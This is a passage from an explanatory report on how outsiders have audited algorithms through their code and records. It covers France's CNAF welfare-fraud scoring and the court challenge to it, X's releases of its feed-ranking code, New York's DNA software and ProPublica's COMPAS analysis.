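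La Quadrature also argued that nobody needed the formula to predict whom it would target. Benefits for people in unstable situations have complicated rules and require frequent declarations, so overpayments concentrate there, and any model that looks for overpayments will find the same people. If that is right, the code added little to the central conclusion. But it did undermine one defence of the algorithm. A director of one of the local offices had called it "neutral", and even the opposite of discrimination, on the grounds that no one could explain why it picked a file. The code disproved that premise, because anyone with the list of coefficients can explain the choice.

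### The agency's defence

CNAF told the journalists that its variables were statistically justified and that it used them "without discriminatory intent". It did not supply the statistics at the time, and its director, Nicolas Grivel, confirmed to Le Monde that the agency had never audited any of its models for bias. France's data protection authority had approved the system in 2010. La Quadrature du Net's *CAF* criticizes the approval for ignoring the risk of discrimination and recommending little beyond encrypting the database.

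The agency trains its models on households that it selects at random for an annual survey. This is a good answer to the common criticism that such systems learn from records that simply reflect whom officials suspected in the past. The survey also suggests that the differences between groups are real. CNAF's *Modèle DMDE 2018*, a table of the variables in the model used from late 2019 to January 2026, reports that 18.7 percent of single-parent families in the sample had a large, lasting overpayment, compared with 6.6 percent of couples with children.

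The model also finds more overpayments than random selection does. Of the more than 700,000 investigations it triggered from 2019 to 2023, 35 percent ended with the household repaying money, compared with about 15 percent of random checks in 2016 and 2017. In 17 percent of the investigations, CNAF owed the household money. Many of the people the model selected therefore went through an intrusive check and owed nothing.

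CNAF often points out that the model accounts for less than 1 percent of its checks, but 92 percent of the 31.5 million checks in 2024 were automatic corrections from data exchanges with other bodies. Of the 91,000 checks that agents made on the spot, 46 percent came from the model.

### The release of January 2026

On 15 January 2026, CNAF published the source code of the model it had just put into service. CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) presents this as the first time the code has been available online. An ethics committee that first met in March 2025 had advised on the design. CNAF excluded gender, nationality, address and behavioural data such as logins and emails. It kept sensitive variables only where the benefit rules could explain a link with overpayments.

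CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) lists the weights as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and an odds ratio is the number by which a trait multiplies those odds. It equals e raised to the power of the coefficient, so multiplying odds ratios is equivalent to adding coefficients. There are two sets of weights for now, because since March 2025 the state has filled in most income declarations in advance, which prevents many errors. The table below applies the post-change weights to two invented households, each with two young children.

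| Characteristic | Couple | Single parent |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Both work: 0.8 | Works: 1 |
| Income, relative to the minimum wage | At least twice: 0.4 | 0.6 to 1 times: 1 |
| All benefits, average per month | Under €200: 1 | €200 to €1,400: 1.8 |
| In-work benefit, average per month | None: 1 | Over €250: 2.6 |
| Moves on or off minimum income benefit in two years | None: 1 | One: 1.5 |
| Product | 0.32 | 7.02 |

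Every other variable is at its neutral value for both. In the model, the single parent's odds of a large overpayment are about 22 times the couple's (7.02 / 0.32). If the couple had a 2 percent chance, the single parent's would be about 31 percent. The 2 percent is only an illustration, because the note omits the constant needed to turn the ratios into a score between 0 and 1. The gap comes from income and benefits, not from any penalty in the table for single parenthood itself. A person who finds a low-paid job after a spell on minimum income has most of the traits that widen it.

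Published weights can also correct an official description. The agency's list of criteria includes maintenance payments, which suggests that receiving them affects the score. In the weights for the earlier period, having to answer the question about maintenance raises a household's score, whatever the answer. Households that declare maintenance and households that declare none both have an odds ratio of 1.9, compared with 1 for households to which the question does not apply.

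CNAF built the new model from 12,000 randomly checked files, and only about 1 percent of them, some 120 households, had changed their self-employment status. The note gives an odds ratio of 1.8 for that group but still no margin of error, which La Quadrature had requested in 2022.

The agency also put the weights of the previous model online, by late February 2026. They contained something that no reader of the older code could have known. From late 2019 until January 2026, having a nationality from outside the European Union multiplied the odds by 1.6, and being a single-parent family multiplied them by 1.7 compared with a couple with children. In this respect the version that CNAF withheld was more open to challenge than the versions it released. On disability the comparison runs the other way. People receiving disability benefit had an odds ratio of 0.5 or 1.1, depending on how often the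 agency assessed their income, so the striking result for disabled workers in the 2014 model may not have held for its successor. (The table needs some care in any case. It gives the share of households with a birth grant that had a large overpayment as 788 percent.)

### Before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024, La Quadrature and fourteen other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. Ten more joined in January 2026, according to the coalition's statement *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (ENAR, 2026). The organisations argue that the system processes far more personal data than its purpose justifies, that it discriminates, and that each score is an automated decision of a kind that EU data protection law restricts.

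On the last point, CNAF replies that its staff decide whom to check. It told the court that 37 percent of people with scores between 0.9 and 1 had not been checked a year later. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique*, a brief of December 2025, uses the same table to argue the opposite. Within a year, officials had checked 28 percent of people with scores between 0.6 and 0.7, 54 percent of those between 0.7 and 0.8, 60 percent of those between 0.8 and 0.9, and 63 percent of those between 0.9 and 1. The staff do have discretion, but they work from a list sorted by score, and the sorting has a large effect on whom they check. Neither side could have obtained these figures from the source code.

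The most important document in the dispute is probably an internal study from October 2025, in which CNAF's statistics department compared the households with the top 5 percent of scores to all recipients in 2024, for both the outgoing model and the new one. CNAF gave the study to its ethics committee, and plaintiffs who sit on the committee passed it to the court. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief of 28 January 2026, the new model still over-represents single parents, particularly single mothers, as well as people on low incomes and households with a member from outside the EU. The model includes neither gender nor nationality as a variable, so someone who read only the published code could easily conclude that CNAF had solved the problem.

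CNAF objects that its own study is neither reliable nor significant. The plaintiffs answer that the study covers all recipients, so there is no sampling error, and that the top 5 percent includes nearly everyone officials check because of the model, since such checks reached about 1.9 percent of households in 2021. For the outgoing model, the study also compares high scorers with the people officials checked in 2024, and the two groups are similar in most categories. CNAF's objection is therefore hard to sustain on over-representation. But the study does not settle whether the model is wrong more often about single mothers than about others, and French law allows a difference in treatment that is a necessary and appropriate means to a legitimate aim.

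Both sides agree that the model targets poorer households. CNAF says this follows from how the model is built, because most of the benefits at risk of overpayment go to people with low incomes. It adds that random selection would mean more checks on households with no income. The plaintiffs distinguish between using someone's family situation to calculate a benefit, which is unavoidable, and using it to choose whom to investigate. Thirteen days after the code was published, their brief used it to list the new odds ratios above 1 and named the ground of discrimination for each.

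Much may depend on who bears the burden of proof, especially for outsiders who cannot obtain the agency's data. In October 2025 the Défenseure des droits, the French ombudsperson, told the court that CNAF had not shown that the extra checks on protected groups were necessary, or that there was no indirect discrimination. The coalition's statement that she "confirmed" serious discrimination overstates her conclusion, which helps the plaintiffs most if CNAF bears the burden. French law places it on the defendant once a claimant has presented facts that suggest discrimination, but CNAF argues that this rule does not apply in a case without identified victims.

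CNAF's own advisers saw the risk. According to minutes published by CNAF (2025), its ethics working group was reminded that the Council of Europe has urged governments since 2017 to abandon targeting models, which would mean choosing cases at random or justifying the targeting very rigorously.

Five days after releasing the new code, CNAF filed a brief that, according to the plaintiffs, still defended keeping the current version secret and did not mention the release. The written phase was due to close at the end of January 2026, and the plaintiffs expected a hearing that spring. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published ruling.

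### Rotterdam: the model and the records

The reporters who examined Rotterdam's welfare algorithm had the trained model and real records, and they needed both more than their colleagues in France did. CNAF's formula is a sum, so a reader can work out the effect of each answer by hand. Rotterdam's model uses branching decision trees, and a reader would learn very little from a printout of them.

With these records, the Rotterdam team could run its gender test on real people without having to guess which combinations of traits occur together, a problem in both French analyses. A comparable test of the 2014 French model would require CNAF's files. La Quadrature acknowledged the difference and pointed readers to the Rotterdam work as an alternative method.

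Reporters had deeper access to Rotterdam's system, but CNAF can defend the accuracy of its predictions more convincingly because it trained its model on a random sample. Neither team of journalists could obtain outcomes for individual people, so neither could compare error rates between groups.

### Admissions code on scanned pages

In 2016, Droits des lycéens, a French association of school pupils, campaigned for access to the code of Admission Post-Bac, the national system that allocated places in higher education. The education ministry released the code that October as scanned pages. Volunteers had to retype it before they could search it, and they could not run it because they did not have the database it used.

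Outsiders could still learn something by reading the code, because the program applied rules written by people rather than learned from data. For oversubscribed university courses without selective entry, it gave priority by school district and by how high the applicant had ranked the course, and then drew lots. A reader can find out whether the state uses a lottery without running the code.

The government replaced the system in 2018 with Parcoursup and published the code of the central program in a usable form. By then, however, much of the decision had moved to the universities, which rank their own applicants, often using a spreadsheet or small program set up by each department. The published code therefore doesn't show applicants why a department ranked them where it did. The Conseil d'État ruled in 2019 that a students' union had no right to see these local procedures, although applicants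 could ask about their own case. The Constitutional Council accepted the restriction in 2020, but required universities to publish their criteria after each admissions round and to state how far they had used algorithms.

### A DNA program in court

Defendants have a stronger claim to see code than researchers do, because the state is using its output to imprison them. They also have a judge who can order disclosure. New York City's medical examiner developed a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool to interpret traces that mix the DNA of several people. It calculates a likelihood ratio:

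likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA result if the suspect contributed / probability of the result if an unknown person did instead

A ratio of 1,000 means the result is a thousand times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture than if it is not. Jurors cannot check this number, and for years the defence could not either, because the city refused to hand over the code.

In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered New York City to give the source code of its DNA analysis program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, to the defence of Kevin Johnson, who faced a weapons charge. Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist working for the defence, found that under certain conditions the program dropped some of the DNA data from its calculation. The city laboratory's published description did not mention this, and users would not necessarily have noticed. Adams concluded that there was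 serious reason to question whether the program behaved correctly. The laboratory continued to defend the program's reliability.

The prosecution withdrew the DNA evidence before the judge ruled on it, and Johnson pleaded guilty, so no court decided in his case whether the hidden step made the program unreliable. In October 2017 Caproni lifted the secrecy order at the request of the newsroom ProPublica, which published the code. By then the laboratory had switched to another program, after using the old one in more than 1,300 cases. Reopening those cases has proved difficult. In 2020 New York's highest court held, in the case of Cadman Williams, that the trial judge should have examined whether scientists generally accepted the program before letting a jury hear its results. The court still upheld the conviction because it considered the other evidence sufficient.

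The review succeeded for much the same reasons as the examination of Volkswagen's software. Adams could compare the code with a published method, and a departure from that method counts as a fault whatever its effect. The readers of CNAF's code had no comparable specification. They could establish what the program did, but not whether it should have done so. The Conseil d'État is now considering that question.

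### Which programs get read

Reading one program's code can establish that something happened. Such readings showed that CNAF raised people's scores for being foreign and that the New York program discarded data. A reading can also refute a general claim, such as that nobody can explain an algorithm's choices. It cannot show how common such things are in government software, because nobody chose these programs at random.

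Before outsiders can read a public algorithm's code, somebody has to know that the program exists and suspect it of doing harm. The country needs an access law that covers code, and the requesters need money, patience and a programmer, which the French groups had and most welfare recipients do not. The program also has to be simple enough to be worth the effort. Finally, a reader who finds nothing wrong has little reason to write it up, and an editor has even less reason to publish it. These conditions favour programs with faults, so the share of published readings that report harm will be higher than the share of programs that cause it.

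Refusals have the opposite effect, because agencies choose what to release and may hold back the versions they would find hardest to defend, as the nationality variable in CNAF's withheld model suggests. Lighthouse Reports describes access to runnable code as rare, even after years of requests across Europe. The published cases cannot show which of the two effects is larger. To find out, an audit office with legal powers would have to list all the programs a government uses to make decisions about people, audit a random sample and publish its findings on each, including those with nothing wrong.

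## Platform code read by outsiders

Unlike CNAF, which released its code under pressure, X (formerly Twitter) has published parts of its feed-ranking code without being legally required to. It is the only major social network to have published such code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. Its releases therefore show what a company discloses voluntarily.

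They can also be measured against a promise Elon Musk made on 31 March 2023, a few months after he bought Twitter, that any interested person would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

### The releases from 2023 to 2026

The company put the first version on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on the day of Musk's promise. It covered the "For You" timeline, the feed of posts the system picks for each user. A critic quoted by Fortune (2023) called the release "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo". In CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Sol Messing found it highly redacted and incomplete, though he saw nothing to suggest the published parts were inauthentic.

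Musk also said in 2023 that the company would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. The public code received two substantive updates in the next two and a half years, in July 2023 and September 2025. (Some news reports state that X never updated it, which is wrong but understandable.)

In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in a separate repository. PPC Land reported that Musk had promised a new version every four weeks. According to the documentation, X had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" and now relied on a model derived from Grok, the language model made by its sister company xAI. So rules that a reader could once find in the code had moved into the model's weights. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that this release too was "redacted" and worried that it gave a pretence of transparency. Leibniz-HBI's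 *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* noted that Grok's role in choosing posts remained unclear.

The next updates were more useful. In May, X added a version of the pipeline that outsiders could run, with a pre-trained model (xAI, *x-algorithm*, 2026). In July, Musk promised to open the entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that it matched the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). On 13 August, X published a much larger release, including ranking weights and filtering code. As of early December, no results of a third-party check appear to be public.

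### Tracing the timeline back to its sources

The most thorough reading so far is an audit by Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen. They examined the September 2025 version of the older repository, which contains about 615,000 lines of code, mostly in the languages Scala and Java. Reading it all would have taken too long and would still have missed much of what determines the feed, because X keeps many of the settings elsewhere. They worked backwards from what users see:

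1. From X's help pages and its staff's posts, they listed the features that X described as live or new, such as Grok and paid verification.
2. They found the code that assembles the timeline and followed its connections to each of those features.
3. They checked whether the served pipeline could reach each piece of code, and set aside anything it could not reach.
4. They traced every signal a component used to its origin, until they found it in the release or the trail ended.
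5. They graded each component by how much an outsider could inspect, and recorded every missing piece that live code depended on.

The outside readers used X's own statements only to decide where to look, and relied on the code itself to establish what it did. They used Anthropic's Claude models to locate definitions and trace references across files, and checked the results themselves. Such tools make a shortage of skilled readers less of an obstacle than it was in 2023, though no tool can recover a setting that X has not published. X's vice president of product, Keith Coleman, suggested that users give the code and their account data to a language model to learn what affects their posts' visibility, according to Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026).

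Bekavac and Mayer sorted the components into four tiers:

| Tier | What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale of 0 to 100 |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in force | The reduction for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| III. Interface only | A call to an outside service, and the kind of answer it returns | The component that attaches Grok's labels to posts |
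| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into the feed |

The tiers matter because a reader can easily mistake one for another. Someone who finds a rule in tier II knows that X can apply it, but not how strongly X applies it or whether X has switched it off.

### One reply's route to the feed

Bekavac and Mayer illustrated the tiers by tracing how a reply from a user with a paid blue checkmark is scored for a viewer who does not follow that user.

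The system first gathers about 1,700 posts for the viewer. One component draws on about 35 sources of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, and settings outside the code determine which sources run. The reply must then pass several fixed rules, which a reader of the code can check completely. For example, it must be less than 48 hours old, and the viewer must not have seen it already.

Next, the system attaches information about the reply, including the author's checkmark, a measure of how well the post matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels. All of it comes from services outside the release. A ranking model called Navi, also outside the release, predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, such as liking or replying. The code combines them as follows:

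score = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅) × 0.75 × 0.75

Each p is a predicted probability, and each w is the weight X gives to that kind of engagement. The first 0.75 applies because the viewer does not follow the author, and the second because the post is a reply. Together they multiply the score by 0.5625. Both 0.75 factors are defaults that X can override in production.

The release defines 30 ranking weights, all set to zero by default. Every post would therefore score zero, whatever Navi predicted, so the published code does not rank anything. A reader could see that X had a way to penalise a stranger's reply, but not whether X valued a reply more than a like. On this evidence, the release failed the test Musk had set.

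After scoring, four filters can remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The system then mixes the remaining posts with advertisements and about twenty other modules. Most of the positions are in the code, but a video carousel depends on a product that X did not release.

Other researchers ran into the same limits. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026), a study of how to promote credible posts, reports that it could not use X's own ranking as a baseline because the system needs users' private data and X had withheld the top-level files for assembling the program.

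### Code that no longer runs

The September 2025 update rebuilt the timeline around a single pipeline but left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository. Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 parameters that this old code reads but that the 2025 release does not define. The July 2023 version defined all 36, including the 17 engagement weights of the old ranker and switches for filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links.

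Searching X's 2025 code for "competitor" turns up filters that no user-serving pipeline in the release reaches, so the release does not support the claim that X was suppressing its rivals. A reader who did not check whether the filters were reachable might well make that claim, and Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that they would have reported such mechanisms themselves without that check.

The check follows the pipelines that X registered in the published code, which may differ from those that X runs. So although it can prevent false findings about the release, it cannot prove that X has stopped doing something.

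### What the code revealed about paid verification

Twitter's blue checkmark once identified accounts that the company considered authentic and notable, but X now sells it with a subscription. The March 2023 code showed that the platform multiplied a paying author's scores by 4 for viewers who followed the author and by 2 for those who did not. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that the subscription page advertised priority for replies but did not mention this boost for ordinary posts.

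The size of the advantage was harder to establish, because doubling a post's score does not double its audience. The post may move above a dozen competing posts if their scores are slightly higher, but it may not move at all if their scores are ten times higher. Engagement with the post can also affect whom the system shows it to later. The Knight First Amendment Institute concluded that only Twitter could know the effect, and only if it had run the experiments.

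By 2025 the explicit boosts had disappeared or remained only in code that no longer ran, but the ranking model still used the checkmark as an input. A model that learns from past engagement could learn to rank paying authors higher or lower without anyone writing a rule. Bekavac and Mayer also found an older recommendation service that puts verified authors first by default, and the released code for push notifications still calls it.

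One proposed test is to score matched posts with the checkmark on and off, then compare the results. Journalists did essentially the same with gender in Rotterdam, where they had the model. X's release doesn't include the model, so outsiders can tell that payment is an input to the ranking but not whether it still helps a post rank higher.

The repository's version history is probably the strongest evidence here. Bekavac and Mayer could compare earlier versions of the code and date the removal of the written rule. Publishing only the latest code would have hidden that the rule ever existed.

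### What Grok's labels hide

When X switches on the Grok layer, the layer attaches 13 annotations to every post in the ranking pipeline, including labels for spam, violence, low quality and "slop" (poor, often machine-made content). The code shows which filters use the labels, but X did not publish the prompts, the model or the criteria. An author whose post Grok wrongly labels as spam could find the filter in the code without learning why Grok applied the label.

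A label is weak evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer report that the "safety blocklist" in Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, included the websites of The New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

The 2023 release included the code for training an abuse classifier, but not its weights or data. Grok is harder to audit even with full access, because the system stores one set of labels for each post and running the model again on the same post might produce different ones. To examine a particular decision, an auditor would need the stored label as well as the prompt and the model.

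One annotation labels a post's political inclination as, for example, left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer checked and found no filter, score adjustment or model input that used it, so their reading supported the company on this point.

The code X released can count how many left, right and neutral posts each viewer receives, and log the counts with the viewer's user ID. The setting is off by default, and the release does not show whether X turned it on or what other services did with the results. EU data protection law gives special protection to information about political opinions, and the Digital Services Act bans targeting advertisements by profiling people with such information.

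### The release of August 2026

X told reporters that its August codebase was roughly 10 to 15 times larger than its previous release, according to Global Dating Insights' *X Opens More of Its Ranking Algorithm Code to The Public*. The most detailed description of its contents comes from Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on a Russian security news site. The new repository replaces the zeros with working values, including these:

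| Action the model predicts | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote or send in a private message | 5 each |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

Readers soon misinterpreted the weights in X's code. A report has a weight of -234 and a like has a weight of 0.5, so people began to claim that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day X's developers added an explanation that each weight multiplies the predicted probability of an action, not the number of times users have taken it. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like.

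Suppose the model predicts a 5 percent chance that a viewer will like a post, a 0.5 percent chance that they will reply and a 0.002 percent chance that they will report it. The like adds 0.025 to the post's score, the reply adds 0.025 and the report subtracts about 0.005, for a total of about 0.045. If the model instead predicted a 0.1 percent chance of a report, that term would be −0.234 and the total would fall to −0.184, although no weight had changed and nobody had reported the post. The score depends on the predictions, and outsiders would need the trained model to reproduce them.

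The published values also let people who think X rewards arguments cite the weight given to replies and show how it has changed. In 2023, documentation in a companion repository gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that the reply weight has since fallen from 13.5 to 5, which makes a reply worth 10 likes.

The new code also clarifies some practices that users had long guessed at. Posts with certain labels stay visible to an author's followers, but the system stops recommending them to strangers. This may explain why some people believe X has secretly restricted them ("shadowbanning") even though their regular readers still respond. Another rule can boost posts by little-known accounts. The factor of 0.75 for strangers' posts appears again, so that default in the 2025 code was a good guide to the later setting, although the defaults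 for the weights were no guide.

X's new repository describes a rewritten system, which Bekavac and Mayer did not examine. Their audit had begun before X released it, and X's help pages still referred to the older code. Their 13 gaps nevertheless provide a useful checklist for the August release:

| Component | Missing from the 2025 release | After August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navi ranking model | Model, inputs and learned weights | Not released, but the new system ranks with Phoenix |
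| Phoenix ranking model | Model and definitions of what it predicts | Partly closed: X published the training and serving code, but apparently not the trained weights in use |
| Interest-similarity scores | The services that supply them, and a switch | Partly closed: X published code for grouping accounts by interest |
| Reputation score | Settings and data for the calculation | Apparently open |
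| Production of Grok's labels | Prompts, model and storage program | Apparently open |
| Definitions of Grok's labels | Full list, including political categories | Unclear: X named many safety labels, but their criteria may still be missing |
| Grok's topic categories | The identifiers that match scores to topics | Apparently open |
| Evergreen posts | How posts get onto the list | Apparently open |
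| Evergreen videos | How videos get into the index | Apparently open |
| Gold, gray and legacy checkmarks | How X assigns them | Apparently open |
| Video carousel | The whole product | Apparently open |
| Ranking weights | The values in force | Closed for the main weights |
| Switches for Grok, Phoenix, evergreen content and logging | Whether each one is on | Partly closed: Phoenix is in use, but the other settings are unclear |

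By this count, the August release closed one gap, narrowed three and made the one about Navi largely irrelevant. Items are listed as "apparently open" because published descriptions of the release do not mention them, though a full audit might find some. The closed gap matters because the weights show what X wants the feed to encourage. The release still falls short of Musk's 2023 promise because readers cannot work out what a particular user will probably see.

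### Who can use it, and for what

Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that Coleman said X wanted outsiders to audit and criticise the code. Bekavac and Mayer found, however, that commentary on the 2025 update consisted largely of informal posts, many by people trying to reach a larger audience. These readers are competent but have little interest in holding X to account.

Researchers have made some use of the releases. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* reconstructs the 2023 ranking system to study how false posts spread, and also tries the 2026 weights. Its results apply directly to the reconstruction, but to X only as far as the published design matches the one users encountered, which outsiders cannot confirm.

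Someone who suspects that X has hidden their posts can learn more about their own case from another part of the August release than from the source code. A trial tool called "Under the Hood" lets selected users download a summary of the labels that X applied to their account and posts over the past month and that might have limited their visibility. The account must be at least a year old and have published at least ten posts in that month. The summary does not include the reason a classifier applied a label. In September X also began telling users when local laws had reduced a post's visibility (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*).

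Together, the releases are good evidence that a mechanism existed in the published code on a given date, and that X later changed it. They can also support or contradict specific company statements. They are poor evidence of how much a mechanism affected the feed, and they provide no evidence about rival platforms, which have not published their code. X, like CNAF, may also have held back the parts it would find hardest to defend.

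### What European law can demand

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce the risks they create in areas such as elections, public health and fundamental rights, including risks from the design of their recommendation systems. Users are entitled to a plain-language description of the main factors behind their recommendations and to at least one feed that does not rely on profiling them.

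Regulators can require a platform to explain the design and logic of its recommendation system. Vetted researchers, approved by the authorities under a formal procedure, can obtain the non-public data they need to assess these risks. The act neither mentions nor excludes source code in that provision.

Bekavac and Mayer treat the gaps they found as a list of things to request. For paid verification, a researcher could ask for the model's scores with the checkmark switched on and off. For Grok, they could ask for the prompts, a sample of stored labels and figures on how often each label is wrong. The partial release made these requests possible, and they are much more precise than asking X whether its algorithm is fair. Researchers would still need production logs to find out which mechanisms were active.

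Such evidence could also affect liability. American and European law give platforms limited protection from liability for what their users post. Bekavac and Mayer argue that this protection does not cover a platform's own design decisions, so it matters whether a harm came from users' posts or from a rule that promoted them. In 2023, the US Supreme Court declined to decide whether the American protection covers algorithmic recommendations.

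In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act for three breaches, which concerned the design of the paid checkmark, the company's public database of advertisements and researchers' access to data. X had voluntarily published hundreds of thousands of lines of code, but the Commission found that it had not given the access that the law required. The Commission also objected that the checkmark signals verification when users only have to pay for it, which anyone could establish without reading the code. The decision did not concern ranking, so it did not address the score boosts that the 2023 code had revealed.

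## Tests from outside and the value of deeper access

The European Commission could object to X's checkmark without reading any code, and most published audits of algorithms also work from outside. The auditor submits inputs and compares the outputs. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of 62 audits, describes one in which Latanya Sweeney analysed 2,184 searches for people's names and found that advertisements suggesting an arrest tended to appear with names associated with Black people. In another, researchers created artificial users and found that those posing as white received more housing advertisements, while those posing as Black received more advertisements for predatory rent-to-own schemes.

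Tests like these show how a system treats people, which may be enough for a regulator to open a case, but they seldom show why. The arrest advertisements, for example, could have come from the advertisers' own choices or from software that had learned what people click on, and who is responsible depends on which it was.

Auditors rarely get to see the source code. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits*, reviewed 176 peer-reviewed audits of online platforms and found only one that inspected it. According to Bekavac and Mayer, that audit examined 59 open-source news apps. Their own later audit of X also inspected source code. Of the 176 studies, 87 collected results without imitating any particular kind of user, 48 imitated particular users, and 32 recruited real ones. Urman and colleagues attribute the shortage of code audits to the closed code of large technology companies,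 so the count reflects what auditors could obtain and is weak evidence of which method finds more.

The review also shows where outside testing is easy. It covered 67 studies of Google Search and only two of Instagram. It left out systems that the public cannot use directly, such as police face recognition. Nobody outside CNAF, for example, can enter a household's details and see its score. To audit such a system without its code, outsiders need records of its past decisions.

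### COMPAS and its error rates

The best-known audit based on such records concerns COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Its maker, Northpointe (later Equivant), derives a set of scores from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the company gave the newsroom the basics of its formula in 2016 but withheld the calculations as proprietary.

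ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains what the journalists did instead. Under Florida's open-records law they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth to public criminal records, and checked a random sample of 400 matches, of which 3.75 percent were wrong. They then asked who had been arrested for a new offence within two years. For 7,214 people they had a long enough record to compare the prediction with the outcome:

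| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, rated medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, rated medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
| False-positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False-negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Rearrested, as a share of those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

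The false-positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom COMPAS had rated medium or high. For Black defendants it is 805 out of 1,795, almost twice the rate for white defendants. (People often misread it as the share of higher-rated defendants who stayed out of trouble, which was 37 percent for Black defendants and 41 percent for white ones. ProPublica made the same slip in its answer to the company.)

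Northpointe replied that the score was unbiased because people of both races who received a medium or high rating were rearrested at about the same rate, roughly 60 percent. It argued that an unbiased rule naturally produces different false positive rates when groups have different distributions of scores.

The arithmetic largely supports this. Let r be the share of a group that is rearrested, v the share of its higher-rated members who are rearrested, and m the share of its rearrested members whom the score had rated low. Then:

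false-positive rate = [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

In Broward County, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were rearrested. Suppose the risk score had been equally accurate for both groups, so that in each group 61 percent of defendants labelled high risk were rearrested and the score missed 37 percent of those who were rearrested, as in the whole sample. The false-positive rates would still have been about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. The different arrest rates therefore account for about 16 of the 21 percentage points between the groups' actual false-positive rates. If a score is equal across groups on those two measures of accuracy, its false-positive rates can be equal only if the arrest rates are too.

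ProPublica accepted that the company's point was true but thought it incomplete. A judge wants to know how often a high rating is right, while a defendant who would not have reoffended wants to know the chance of getting a high rating anyway. Both figures come from the same table. Nobody could learn from the source code which figure a court ought to care about, or how far the arrest rates reflect where police look for crime. The invented fraud example illustrated this problem with official records.

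Others attacked the study's statistics. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder on the US courts' website, concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists had made a mistake in putting their dataset together, which inflated the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake had little effect on the false-positive rates, so the central finding still held.

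### What the secret formula left open

ProPublica's second claim did depend on how COMPAS works. After controlling for age, sex, earlier offences and later rearrest, ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. This suggests that race, or something closely connected with it, affected the score.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, disputed this by trying to reconstruct the formula. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gave the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest, and three subscales built from the questionnaire. Their reasoning ran as follows:

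1. According to the guide, only the two age variables can lower the score.
2. The lowest score at any given age should therefore belong to somebody with no earlier arrests and nothing else that raises the score.
3. If the guide's formula is right, those lowest scores should fall in a straight line as age rises.
4. In the Broward data the line was bent. It fell by about 0.2 points a year up to the age of 22, but by only 0.025 a year after 48.

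If a model estimates the effect of age incorrectly, part of that effect can appear to be an effect of race, because age and race were correlated in the data. Rudin and colleagues criticise ProPublica for assuming that the effect of age is linear. ProPublica's published results use three age bands instead, but these have a similar weakness because they treat a defendant of 26 like one of 44. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the age effect from the COMPAS scores, adding race barely improved their predictions of what remained. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly, if at all, once age and criminal history are accounted for.

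Their reconstruction also has gaps. The subscales draw on 40 questionnaire items, but the researchers could work out only 15, including none of the 12 on education and work or the 10 on substance abuse. One question, about how hard it is to find a job paying above the minimum wage, could well stand in for race. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify their hypotheses.

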